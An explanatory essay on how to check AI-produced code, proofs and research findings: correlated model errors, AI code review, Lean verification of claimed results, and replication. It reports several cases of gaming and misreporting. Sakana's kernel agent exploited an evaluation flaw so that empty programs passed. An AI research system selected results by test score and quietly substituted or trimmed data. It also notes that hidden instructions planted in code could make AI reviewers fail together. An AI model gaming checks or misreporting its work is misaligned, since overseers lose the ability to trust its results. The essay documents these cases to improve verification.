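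About half of the faults involved two or more programs, and in some cases the programs shared the same subtle mistake. To decide whether three points lie on a straight line, a program can measure the angle at one of them and check whether it is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one student forgot the 180-degree case. Knight and Leveson suggested that compilers and tests may catch individual slips but miss shared misunderstandings. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines the resulting trade-off, in which debugging makes each version more reliable but may make the versions more alike.

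Algirdas Avizienis, who had helped invent the voting method, and several of his former students objected that the experiment's student programmers had followed no strict development process, that 200 tests were too few, and that the problem was too small. Their own experiment at UCLA had found only one pair of identical faults among the 82 removed before the programs were accepted.

In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson pointed out that the UCLA team had counted identical faults rather than failures on the same input, even though different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. The published UCLA results also included no statistical test of independence, and the UCLA specification had dictated many of the algorithms, which left the programmers little room to differ. A NASA experiment with 20 programs, in which one of the critics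 had taken part, had also rejected independence. The reply is convincing on independence, the only thing Knight and Leveson claimed to have tested. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) later concluded that minor changes in how the programmers worked would do little to prevent shared failures.

Voting still helped a lot. In the original experiment, a single program failed on 0.07% of inputs on average, while a vote among three failed on 0.004%. If the programs had failed independently, the vote would have failed on about 0.0001%. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that, at the reliability life-critical systems need, no experiment can justify assuming that programs fail independently. By the 3/n limit, showing that two programs fail together less than once in a billion uses would take three billion tests, and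 engineers who could run that many wouldn't need the assumption.

### Do language models make the same mistakes?

Programmers share textbooks and habits of thought, and language models probably have even more in common, because their makers train them on much of the same text and code. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. In a larger set of 349 models, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

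Models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers, and so did more accurate models, even from different companies. A model from Google and one from the company Writer agreed on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no published connection between them. If the pattern continues, the strongest models will make the most similar mistakes, and those are the models a team would most want as reviewers.

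Part of this agreement may come from bad questions. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) looked at questions that all or nearly all of 37 models had apparently got wrong, and found that flaws in the test caused some of the agreement.

Polling several models does not necessarily help. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but on the questions they got wrong, the models picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The vote weighted weak and strong models equally, though, and a better way of combining the same answers might be more accurate.

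Eckhardt and Lee's formula depends on how often models fail on the same task, which agreement on wrong answers doesn't measure. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) measures shared failures in programs that twelve models wrote for 224 problems in five languages. The programs failed on the same tests far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Mixing programs from different models only partly reduced the overlap.

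### AI review of AI-written code

Shared errors make AI reviewers too lenient. Kim and colleagues had some of the models grade others by comparing the others' answers with their own. A grader marks a wrong answer as right if it would have given the same one, so each grader overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, especially those from its own company. The 1Password study had a related shared failure, because its grading models relied on an official fix with the same bug as many of the patches.

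A test can repeat the misunderstanding in the code it checks. Suppose a shop wants a discount on orders over £100, and an AI agent takes this to include orders of exactly £100. It writes code that gives the discount at £100 and a test that expects this, so the test passes. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) points out that having another agent write the tests helps only if that agent doesn't pick up the same misreading, for example from the code or the first agent's explanation of it. Even without seeing either, an agent built on the same model may misread the request in the same way.

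*On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, 2026) reports that when a model wrote its tests after faulty code, those tests detected only 14% of faults, significantly fewer than tests written independently of the code. Having the tests written from the specification before any code exists can avoid some of this loss with almost no extra work.

Models also vary widely in how well they review their own work. In *Articulate but Wrong* (2026), models rewrote old code in a modern style and then judged whether the new version still behaved the same. The behaviour had changed in 262 cases, and the models approved 31.7% of them. Five models missed almost none of their own errors, while another five missed between 20% and 100%. The model that changed the program's behaviour most often, in 65% of its rewrites, recognised all of those errors, while another changed it in 42% of its rewrites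 and approved all of the faulty versions. A low miss rate shows that a model reviews well only if it also accepts sound code, since a model that rejected everything would miss no errors.

*Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) finds that models reject correct code, and that more elaborate instructions can make this worse. Suppose two reviewers each wrongly reject 5% of 900 correct changes, and a change needs approval from both. Together they wrongly reject about 88 changes if their mistakes are independent, compared with 45 if they both reject the same ones. Independence therefore increases false alarms, although it helps catch defects.

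Rejecting working code can also lead the model that wrote it to break it. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026), which considers whether Claude should review Codex's code or the reverse, therefore judges a review by the final program and counts errors fixed separately from errors introduced. Any additional review may find something, so a fair comparison must also give a single model two attempts. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) matches the number of reviews for this reason.

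Some researchers think AI reviewers can already replace people. *The End of Code Review* (2026) recommends using several agents, possibly built on different models, and approving a change only if all of them agree. It concedes that models from one family may overlook the same kinds of flaw they tend to write. It also warns that an attacker could hide instructions to the reviewer in the code. The same text might persuade several models, so an attacker could deliberately make the reviewers fail together.

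*LLMs + Security = Trouble* (Livshits, 2026) is much more pessimistic. It argues that using AI checkers to secure AI-written code leaves a long tail of security bugs that better-resourced or more persistent attackers can still find. The earlier example supports this, because more than 99.9% of the defects that survive both checks are hard ones. But the size of the tail depends on how many defects are hard for every model, and AI checkers can also find bugs that other methods miss, as Mythos Preview did in FFmpeg and OpenBSD.

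Livshits would prefer to enforce security rules during code generation, so that the model cannot produce code that breaks them. He is also doubtful about combining language models with formal proof, because developers would still have to approve specifications and settle ambiguities, and could make mistakes in both.

### Checks with different blind spots

Eckhardt and Lee's formula assumes that both checks are of the same kind, so a defect that is hard for one is equally hard for the other. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, give a more general formula, from earlier work by Littlewood and Miller, that also covers different kinds:

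joint miss rate = pA × pB + Cov(θA, θB).

Here pA and pB are the miss rates of checks A and B. The last term, the *covariance*, is positive if the same defects tend to be hard for both checks. It is negative if defects that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other, in which case the two checks together miss fewer defects than multiplying pA by pB would predict.

Suppose half of a program's defects are rare-trigger bugs in code that a proof covers, and the other half are ordinary bugs in code outside the proof. With invented miss rates, fuzzing and proof might compare like this:

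| Kind of defect | Missed by fuzzing | Missed by proof |
|---|---|---|
| Rare trigger, code covered by the proof | 90% | 2% |
| Ordinary bug, code outside the proof | 10% | 100% |

Each method alone misses about half of all defects, but together they miss only 5.9%, because each is good at finding what the other misses. If they failed independently, about 26% would escape both. Two fuzzers with the same miss rates would together miss 41%, so the choice of method matters far more here than the number of checks.

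The results for Cedar and lean-zip fit this pattern. In both projects, testing found bugs that the proofs did not cover, and work on Cedar's proofs exposed a bug that testing had missed. But neither project measured what share of all defects each method missed, so their results are not enough to calculate a covariance.

Different methods can still miss the same error. A proof and a property-based test that rely on the same weak postcondition will both accept a wrong program that satisfies it. A replication that reuses the original study's code can repeat the mistakes in that code.

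### Pairing a tested system with one that may be perfect

The covariance is usually impossible to measure for two complicated systems, but Littlewood and Rushby found a way to proceed without measuring it when one system is very simple. Their work grew out of the assessment of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station with two systems that can each shut down the reactor. The main one has about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody expected it to be free of defects, and its designers had to show only that it would fail at most once in 1,000 emergencies. The backup is hard-wired and so simple that it may have no design faults.

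Let pA be the chance that the main system fails in an emergency, and pB the chance that the backup is imperfect, meaning that there is at least one emergency in which it would fail. If the backup is perfect, the two can never fail together. If it is imperfect, Littlewood and Rushby assume the worst, that it fails whenever the main system does. A joint failure then requires the main system to fail and the backup to be imperfect, so

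chance of joint failure ≤ pA × pB.

The probabilities can be multiplied here because whether the backup has a design fault does not vary from one emergency to the next. If the main system fails, the emergency may have been a hard one, but that doesn't change the chance that the backup has a design fault. The argument requires two running systems, so it doesn't apply to a single program that has passed both tests and a proof, where nothing else can take over if the program fails.

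In practice, assessors have to estimate both probabilities, and doubts about one system can spread to the other. If the main system fails a test because its designers misunderstood the requirements, the designers of the backup may have misunderstood them too. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add an allowance, C, for causes that could affect both. With a failure rate of one in 1,000 for the main system, a 1% chance that the backup is imperfect, and a C of one in 100,000, the bound is approximately

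0.00001 + 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00002,

or one failure in 50,000 emergencies.

The one in 1,000 is better founded than the 1%. A team can support it with about 3,000 realistic random tests, whereas the 1% is a judgement based on how simple the backup is and how thoroughly people have analysed it. A formal proof can lower the 1%, though not to zero, because the specification may be wrong. Littlewood and Rushby say they chose a cautious value because nobody had experience of estimating such probabilities. *Conservative reasoning about the probability of failure on demand* (Littlewood and Povyakalo, 2013) continued this work. Littlewood and Rushby sum up the resulting rule as "multiply the claims and add the doubts". For example, someone who is 95% sure that pA is below one in 10,000, and 90% sure that pB is too, can be 85% sure that their product is below one in 100 million.

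But improving the two systems barely lowers the bound once C dominates. If pA and pB are both one in 10,000, their product is one in 100 million, but the bound is still about one in 100,000 because of C. Littlewood and Rushby describe a case in which a shared cause disabled a backup. In 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped in flight because their tanks were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers managed the fuel, and the aircraft used whichever one was rated healthier. The selected computer could not send its commands to the pumps. A separate device monitored the fuel levels, but the warning system did not pass on its alarm unless both fuel computers had failed. The designers had misjudged what counts as a healthy computer, and that mistake disabled both the fuel control and the alarm.

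The same arrangement could make AI-written software safer. An AI system might write a complicated heating controller that nobody can fully check, while a separate cut-out with a few lines of proven code switches the boiler off whenever the water is above 90 degrees. Because either device can stop the boiler on its own, the cut-out would sometimes switch off a boiler that was working properly, for instance if its sensor read too high. The cut-out needs its own sensor and switch. If both devices read the same sensor and it sticks at 60 degrees, the boiler can overheat even if the cut-out's code is correct.

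## When does a machine-checked proof settle a mathematical result produced by AI?

A machine-checked proof can come much closer to settling a theorem about whole numbers than a claim about a heating controller, because the theorem doesn't depend on any equipment. But a proof assistant establishes only that the proof supports the statement typed into the file. Somebody still has to confirm that the statement is the one mathematicians care about, that its definitions are right, that the proof brings in no extra assumptions, and that nothing in the file could have interfered with the checker.

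### When the formal statement is too easy

The Erdős–Straus conjecture says that for every whole number n from 2 upwards, there are positive whole numbers x, y and z for which

4/n = 1/x + 1/y + 1/z.

The Erdős–Straus conjecture says that for every whole number n ≥ 2, there are positive whole numbers x, y and z such that 4/n = 1/x + 1/y + 1/z. For example, 4/5 = 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/20. Suppose someone types the formula into Lean and declares all four variables as whole numbers. Lean then uses whole-number division, which drops the remainder, so 4/5 and 1/2 both equal 0. For any n above 4, setting x, y and z to 2 gives 0 = 0 + 0 + 0, and the cases from 2 to 4 are quick to check. Every checker would accept this proof, because it correctly proves a different, trivial statement.

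Something similar may have happened with the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a $1 million Millennium Prize for determining whether a flow that starts smooth can "blow up", reaching infinite speed in a finite time. At the start of 2026, Lean users were discussing a claimed solution that relied on a Lean statement of the problem from a public collection. On the Lean community's Zulip chat, Tomas Skrivan remembered the collection as mostly AI-generated and thought this statement was wrong. He pointed out that a solution's end time, T, was a real number, which can't be infinite. If the statement asks only for a smooth flow up to some finite time, it is much easier than the prize problem, because mathematicians have long known that smooth flows stay smooth for a short while.

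Reservoir's *Millennium Prize Problems in Lean 4*, which appears to describe the same collection, now labels two of its other statements incomplete and "not a valid target", so a proof of either would not settle the corresponding problem.

A statement can also look right but depend on a faulty definition. For example, the zeta function takes one complex number and returns another. The Riemann hypothesis is that, apart from some well-understood exceptions, every input for which the function returns zero has a real part of exactly one half. Stating this takes only a few lines of Lean, but if the library's definition of the zeta function were wrong, a proof would be about some other function.

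Extra assumptions are another danger. Rute (2025), in *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems*, mentions the simple trick of putting contradictory assumptions earlier in the file so that they apply to the theorem. Listing the axioms doesn't reveal these assumptions, because they become part of the theorem's statement, but comparing the statement with a trusted copy does. In the discussion that followed, Niels Voss recalled a case that an axiom list would have caught. Lean users can leave a gap in a proof by writing `sorry`, which normally triggers a warning. In Lean 4.9.0, a failed search for the next step could fill the gap with `sorry` without a warning. Some of the proofs published with DeepSeek-Prover V2, an AI system for proving theorems, relied on that bug.

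### Fermat's Last Theorem

Fermat's Last Theorem is hard to misstate because its statement involves only positive whole numbers, addition and powers. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* describes how Claude agents wrote a complete Lean proof of it in 11 days in August 2026. The proof is 13 million lines long, more than five times the length of Mathlib. It follows a simplified version of the proof Andrew Wiles published in 1995, so it confirmed a result that mathematicians already accepted.

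The agents worked on a platform that divided the proof into about 30,000 theorems and checked each one separately, assuming the theorems it relied on. These checks don't show that the whole proof is sound, since two theorems could each pass by assuming the other. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, the team therefore recompiled all 29,511 theorems used in the final proof, then built them as a single project. The build fails if the final theorem depends on any axiom beyond Lean's three standard ones. Comparator confirmed the theorem's statement and ran the whole proof through Lean's kernel again. Nanoda, modified slightly to run faster, also accepted the proof.

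The final result now depends very little on human reading. A person has to read the one-line statement, from which the project also derives Mathlib's own version of the theorem. Odd definitions used only inside the proof don't undermine the result. If an agent defined a "modular curve" strangely but still reached the right conclusion about whole numbers by valid steps, Fermat's theorem is still true.

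Those definitions matter to anyone who wants to reuse part of the proof. It includes theorems named after Ribet, Mazur and others, but only in the special cases needed to prove Fermat's Last Theorem. According to the project's documentation, none of them "should be cited as a formalisation of the general classical theorem", and nobody has refereed the proof as mathematics.

The agents made mistakes. On the last morning, one reviewed a lemma and passed it, and another then found a counterexample by calculating a case that the first had only argued about. A false lemma that gets past the reviewer of an ordinary paper may end up in print, but here it would have wasted the agents' time, because a sound checker would have rejected any attempted proof of it.

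### Standards for open problems, and the Riemann hypothesis

Claims to have solved an open problem need more care, because no accepted proof exists to compare them with. Rute asked the Lean community for clear guidance on what such a claim must include, and for thorough testing of comparator before anyone needed it. He also proposed *challenge files*, which state an open problem in Lean using only Mathlib's definitions and leave the proof blank. This fixes the statement before anyone has a proof to defend. Rute would allow extra axioms, since an author may need to assume an earlier result that is too hard to formalise, but he thinks each one makes a proof twice as hard to trust.

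Another participant, Elliot Glazer, imagined a website where anyone could submit a proof of the Riemann hypothesis and receive either congratulations or its first error. Less than a year later, Lean users did much the same by hand. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a 17-million-line Lean proof of the hypothesis, which he had found with Claude.

The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it against four criteria published earlier that month:

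1. The statement is correct. Mathlib already contained one, which experts in Lean and in number theory had examined.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people compiled it and obtained the same exported proof.
3. The code proves that statement. Two separate tools compared the theorem with a short file that imports only Mathlib.
4. The proof is valid. Lean's kernel and several other checkers, written in different languages, accepted the exported proof.

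Meeting the second criterion shows that others can reproduce the result, but it adds little evidence that the proof is right, since everyone compiled the same code. The separately written checkers add much more. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two of them, con-leche and con-ron, come with a formal proof, based on set theory, that they can't accept a false proof. All of the checkers worked from exported data, so malicious code in the original files couldn't affect them. But their agreement doesn't show whether the first criterion is met.

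unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) summarises a more detailed record by Andrew Sutherland of MIT. All 175,187 files compiled and passed the kernel, and the five main theorems depend only on the three standard axioms. They include a version of the *generalised* Riemann hypothesis, which extends the claim to a family called Dirichlet L-functions. Mathematicians also conjecture the same thing about much wider families, which the proof does not cover, so a headline about the "generalised" hypothesis could easily mislead.

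Nobody has read the whole proof, which would take about 590 days at one line a second for eight hours a day. Alpöge says his work with Claude also produced more than 250,000 pages, but he had not released them by 22 November, according to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*. On that date, Clay still listed the problem as unsolved. Its rules require a solution to have been in print for at least two years and to be generally accepted, so it can't award the prize before late 2028.

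### Navier–Stokes: a proved theorem and a different paper

OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result came with both a paper and Lean code, and the two do not match. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced in September that an internal model had shown how a smooth fluid that starts at rest can blow up. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to produce and check the Lean version. Three days after the announcement, the Clay Mathematics Institute said the problem had "apparently been settled" and promised an unhurried review. OpenAI does not intend to claim the prize.

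According to the code's description in OpenAI's *NavierStokesAndEuler*, the main theorem is that for every positive viscosity, there are a smooth starting flow and a smooth outside force for which no smooth solution with bounded energy lasts forever. A second theorem gives a similar result for a fluid whose motion repeats in space. Clay's official problem allows both the force and the repeating version. But neither theorem's description mentions the shrinking, spinning vortex in OpenAI's announcement, so readers have to rely on the paper for how the fluid blows up.

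The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* suggests that a Lean proof removes the need to take the company's word for the mathematics. That is true of the theorem but not of the paper. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, show why with a small example. They gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof that

x³ − x² − x + 1 ≥ 0 whenever x ≥ −1.

The faulty proof factorises the left side as (x − 1)(x + 1)². This is wrong because at x = 0 the left side is 1 and the product is −1. When asked to put this argument into Lean, the model used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted the result. Someone who saw only that the code passed might conclude that the original argument was sound.

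Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences in the Navier–Stokes code. One lemma in the paper limits the size of a function and its first m derivatives, using the first m + 4 derivatives of another function, F. The closest Lean theorem is weaker because it needs m + 5 derivatives of F. The difference comes from an infinite sum over the points of a two-dimensional grid. At distance r from the centre, the terms shrink roughly like 1/r³ in the paper and 1/r⁴ in Lean. The number of grid points at that distance grows roughly in proportion to r, so the paper's sum behaves like the sum of 1/r², which is finite. The paper's claim therefore looks right, but Lean has not checked it.

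In another case, the Lean version of a bound on the effect of pressure includes a quantity that the paper's version does not, and the Lean proof uses a different argument. Neither formula follows easily from the other.

Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code shows the theorem is true, and they do not claim that the paper is wrong. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports OpenAI's reply that its models may have found two distinct proofs. If so, Lean has checked one, and referees still need to check the other.

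Bastounis and colleagues also argue that faithfully translating ambiguous mathematical writing is, in general, harder than deciding whether programs stop. Like Rice's theorem, such a limit doesn't prevent people from comparing one paper with its code, as the three of them did.

OpenAI's theorem left open the case with no outside force. On 20 November, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University posted a 79-page paper that claims a blowup in that case too. As of 22 November, they had not released a file of numerical data needed for a key step, so nobody outside the team could fully check the result.

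### Results without a ready-made statement

Mathlib contained a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis before anyone had a proof. For another of OpenAI's results, on Yang–Mills theory, agreeing on the statement was a large part of the work. Physicists use the equations of Yang–Mills theory to describe three of the four fundamental forces. The prize problem asks for a proof that the theory exists as rigorous mathematics and that it predicts no massless particles. In October 2026, OpenAI said that a model had proved the first part.

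A statement of that claim has to define what it means for such a theory to exist. Yang–Mills is one of the two problems that Reservoir's page marks as incomplete, so there may have been no vetted statement to compare the proof with. OpenAI asked five outside physicists to examine the proof. On 10 November they said they were satisfied that the Lean version, about a million lines long, matched the first part of the problem, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. They also said "we do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page written proof, which OpenAI had not published. Confidence in the result therefore depends on the checker for the logic and on a few people for whether the Lean statement matches the problem, though others can now read that statement themselves.

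Few results will get that much attention. In October, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by the model behind its Navier–Stokes proof. Many, but not all, have Lean proofs, and OpenAI says the results without one could contain errors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*. Even with a Lean proof, somebody has to compare its statement with the one in the manuscript. In the discussion that Rute began, Timothy Chow expected this comparison to be much harder for an ordinary theorem in a preprint than for a famous conjecture. The average referee can't easily tell whether two versions of an unfamiliar theorem are the same, and nobody has prepared a challenge file for it.

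### How human checking compares

Human readers miss errors in logic as well as in statements. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) describes an update that addressed errors in 42% of the problems in FrontierMath, a benchmark mathematicians wrote to test AI systems. A benchmark problem gets less scrutiny than an important theorem, so published mathematics is probably much more reliable. But published errors can last a long time. Joseph Tooby-Smith used a Lean formalisation to refute a theorem in a physics paper from 2006.

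Referees do best when a result is famous and several of them work hard on it. Wiles presented his first proof of Fermat's theorem in June 1993. Two months into the checking, a reviewer's question exposed a serious gap, which Wiles took about a year to repair, partly with help from his former student Richard Taylor. No journal could check 722 manuscripts this carefully. Claude's proof of the theorem takes about six hours to compile on a large computer, and anyone who doubts the result can compile it again.

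Lean is also stricter than a human referee, who normally lets an author skip steps that seem obvious. But a referee reads the statement and definitions while following the argument, and may notice that the theorem is trivial or isn't the one in the title. A checker tests only whether the proof is valid, so it would always accept a correct proof of the whole-number version of Erdős–Straus.

### Why mathematics is the easiest case

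Fetzer objected that a program proof only models the physical machine the program runs on. This objection is much weaker for mathematical results, because a theorem such as Fermat's is about numbers, not about how a computer will behave. The computer that checks the proof can malfunction, but people can repeat the check on different machines with different software.

The statement can also be much shorter than the proof. For the Riemann hypothesis, people have to agree on a few lines and the definitions behind them, while software checks 17 million lines. In the programming benchmark VeriContest, by contrast, the typical specification was almost as long as the code. Mathematicians had also agreed on what the Riemann hypothesis says long before anyone had a proof, whereas an AI system often writes a program's specification together with the program.

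A certified proof may explain very little. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* reports that James Maynard of Oxford was 98 or 99% certain of Alpöge's proof. But Alpöge warned that his summary of the parts Claude had worked out "might make zero sense". unwire.hk reports that Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has drafted an explanation of the methods for other mathematicians. The certificate doesn't cover his draft or any later account of the proof, so people will have to read those to check them.

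## What can replication show about an empirical finding produced by AI?

The claims that smart thermostats lower gas bills and that a new training method makes a chatbot more honest are *empirical*. They depend on how homes and chatbots behave, so a proof checker can't settle them. People have to collect evidence and judge how likely that evidence would be if the claim were false. The usual way to get more evidence is to repeat the study, which can mean anything from rerunning the same script to starting over with different homes. Each kind of repetition catches different mistakes.

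### Three ways to repeat a study

Suppose an AI agent compares gas bills in a thousand homes and reports that smart thermostats cut gas use by 12%, but its script silently dropped every home with a missing January reading.

A *reproduction* reruns the agent's script on the agent's data. If the answer is 12% again, the agent didn't invent the number or copy it wrongly, and the files it supplied are complete. But the script still drops the same homes, so the new result has the same defect.

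A *robustness check* keeps the data and changes a choice in the analysis that could reasonably have been made differently. Someone might estimate the missing January readings instead of dropping those homes. If the saving falls to 3%, most of the original result came from dropping them. But no reanalysis will help if the thousand homes were unusual, perhaps because people who buy smart thermostats already pay more attention to their heating.

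A *replication* repeats the study from the start. A second team could recruit another thousand homes, give thermostats to half of them at random, and write its own script. This can expose both the dropped homes and the unusual buyers. But if the second team reuses the first team's script, it will drop homes too. If both teams measure only gas, neither will notice the families who switched to electric heaters.

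A failed replication is also hard to interpret. The original finding may have been false, or the second winter may have been so mild that nobody saved much.

### How much a second result adds

Suppose researchers test 1,000 hypotheses, of which 100 are true. Their studies have 80% *power*, which means that a study detects a true effect 80% of the time, and a 5% false-positive rate. They will get 80 positive results from the true hypotheses and 45 from the 900 false ones, so the chance that a positive finding is true is

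80 / (80 + 45) = 64%.

If independent teams repeat all 125 positive studies with the same power and error rate, about 64 of the 80 true findings and 2.25 of the 45 false ones will test positive again. A finding that is positive in both studies is true with probability 64 / 66.25, or about 97%.

The same calculation is simpler in odds. A positive result is 16 times as likely if the hypothesis is true as if it is false (80% against 5%), so each positive result multiplies the odds by 16. The odds start at 1 to 9, rise to 16 to 9 after the first study, and reach 256 to 9 after the second.

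Rerunning the same faulty code leaves the probability that thermostats save gas at 64%, because the script will return 12% again whether or not they do. The rerun rules out only a made-up or miscopied number.

Many repeats fall between a rerun and a fully independent study. Suppose a fifth of the false positives come from a flaw that the second study shares, such as a borrowed dataset, so the second study always confirms them. A finding that both studies support then has about an 86% chance of being true, instead of 97%. Two AI agents built on similar models may share flaws even if neither borrows anything from the other, because language models tend to make the same mistakes.

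The 5% also holds only if the researchers ran one analysis. An AI agent can easily run 20 and report the best. If the analyses were independent, at least one would come out positive for 64% of the false hypotheses and for nearly all the true ones, so only about 15% of the reported findings would be true. (Analyses of the same data overlap, so the real share would be higher than 15%.) One successful independent replication would raise the 15% to about 73%, because the second team tests only the analysis the agent reported.

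On the assumptions above, about 53% of positive findings should replicate. Human research provides a baseline. In 2015 the Open Science Collaboration, a large group of psychologists, reported its attempts to repeat 100 published psychology studies. Statistically significant results appeared in 97% of the originals and 36% of the replications. A 2018 project repeated 21 social-science experiments from *Nature* and *Science*, and 13 (62%) succeeded. Assuming the same power and error rate as above, a 36% success rate would mean that only about 41% of the original psychology findings were true. This estimate is rough because some replications may have failed for reasons other than a false original finding, but it shows that publication by human scientists is not a high standard. The evidence on AI-produced findings comes from smaller and more varied tests.

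### Speed-ups that came from the test

In February 2025, Sakana AI announced a system that writes programs for graphics chips, the hardware that trains most AI models, and claimed that these programs ran 10 to 100 times faster than the ordinary versions in PyTorch, a standard library. According to *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025), outsiders could not verify the speed-ups. Sakana then admitted that its system had found a memory flaw in the evaluation code that let it avoid the check for correct answers in a number of cases.

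Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* describes how a cheat of this kind can work. The AI writes a program that does nothing. The evaluation code then looks for its output in memory that still holds the right answer from an earlier calculation, and marks the program correct. The program also appears to be extremely fast, because doing nothing takes almost no time. Anyone who reran the evaluation would get the same result.

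Sakana's researchers later studied such flaws in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025). They ran a newer system on 200 tasks from KernelBench, a public benchmark for these programs. The average speed-up was 3.13 times across all the tasks, but 1.49 times without the flawed ones. Some programs that had seemed 50 to 120 times faster were exploiting loopholes. The benchmark also tested each program on only one configuration of inputs, so a program could pass and still fail on data of a different size. Lange and colleagues built a new benchmark that varies the inputs, so every evaluation is also a small test of robustness.

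Sakana had also published about 30,000 of its programs. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) compares a newer system with Sakana's on 59 problems. For each problem, the researchers reviewed the code of the fastest Sakana program recorded as correct. If it gamed the test or merely called PyTorch's own functions, they rejected it and reviewed the next fastest. Reading the code could reveal flaws that rerunning the program would not have shown.

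### What AI-written papers leave out

Graphics programs can be checked against a reference answer, but readers of a research paper have to trust its account of what the researchers did. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested whether that account is reliable when AI systems do the research. They examined two open-source systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, which can run experiments and write papers without human help. The systems had to train a model to recognise a hidden rule in sequences of coloured shapes. The researchers invented the task, so the systems couldn't have seen it before.

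One experiment examined how the systems choose which result to report. In machine learning, researchers train a model on one set of data, use a second (the validation set) to choose between versions, and keep a third (the test set) for a single final measurement. If they choose between versions by test score, they select for luck as well as quality, as the agent did when it reported the best of 20 analyses.

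Luo and colleagues gave each system five finished projects whose training, validation and test scores all ranked them in the same order. The AI Scientist v2 never picked the worst project in 200 trials. The researchers then swapped the test scores so that the project with the worst training and validation scores had the best test score. The AI Scientist v2 now picked that project 49% of the time. For Agent Laboratory, the share rose from 1% to 10%. These increases show that test scores influenced the choice. They don't show how often published results would be wrong, because real projects rarely have such contradictory scores.

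In another experiment, Luo and colleagues deliberately mislabelled 20% or 30% of the test data. With 30% of the labels wrong, even a model that had learned the rule perfectly should score only about 70%, but three of The AI Scientist v2's 20 runs reported 100%. The researchers were checking whether the system had trained on the test data. It had not, but in five of the 20 runs it had used only part of the data or made up a new dataset, and its papers sometimes didn't mention this. Agent Laboratory did the same in two of its 20 runs, and neither paper disclosed it. A reproduction might not have exposed the problem, because code that generates its own easy data will do so again, but running the method on the researchers' data would have exposed it at once.

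The choice of benchmark can mislead readers too. The AI Scientist v2 chose datasets from the easiest of five groups 47% of the time when the task description included the best previous score on each dataset, compared with 18% when the description left the scores out. Agent Laboratory mostly chose the first four datasets in the list.

Luo and colleagues then asked a language model to detect such flaws. It was right 51% of the time when given only the finished paper, which is about chance, and 74% of the time when given the code and the logs of everything the system had tried. They recommend that journals require both the code and the logs.

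That is sensible advice, but the auditor is not accurate enough to rely on alone. With the code and logs, it caught 78% of the flawed cases and wrongly flagged 30% of the sound ones. Half of the test cases contained the flaw in question, some because the researchers had planted it. If only a tenth of submitted papers were flawed, about 22% of the papers it flagged would actually be flawed. Both research systems and the auditor date from 2025, so newer ones may do better.

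### Asking other scientists to check

Human experts can check the statements in a paper directly. In *Kosmos*, Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) describe a system of the same name that analyses a dataset for up to 12 hours, reads about 1,500 papers and writes reports on its findings. They took 102 statements from three reports and asked scientists to test each one with their own analysis or a literature search. The scientists could not see Kosmos's code or the papers it had cited, so they could not follow its steps.

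Mitchener and colleagues found 79.4% of the statements in three Kosmos reports accurate. The rate was 85.5% for statements based on data analysis and 82.1% for those based on the literature, but 57.9% for those that combined the two into an interpretation. The last rate is based on 19 statements, 11 of them accurate, and is compatible with a true rate from about 36% to 77%. Mitchener and colleagues also work for the company that makes Kosmos, and they chose the three reports as representative.

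With an accuracy of 79.4%, errors accumulate when an argument relies on several statements. If a conclusion depends on five such statements and their errors are independent, all five are right only about 32% of the time. Interpretations are also the statements readers are most likely to remember.

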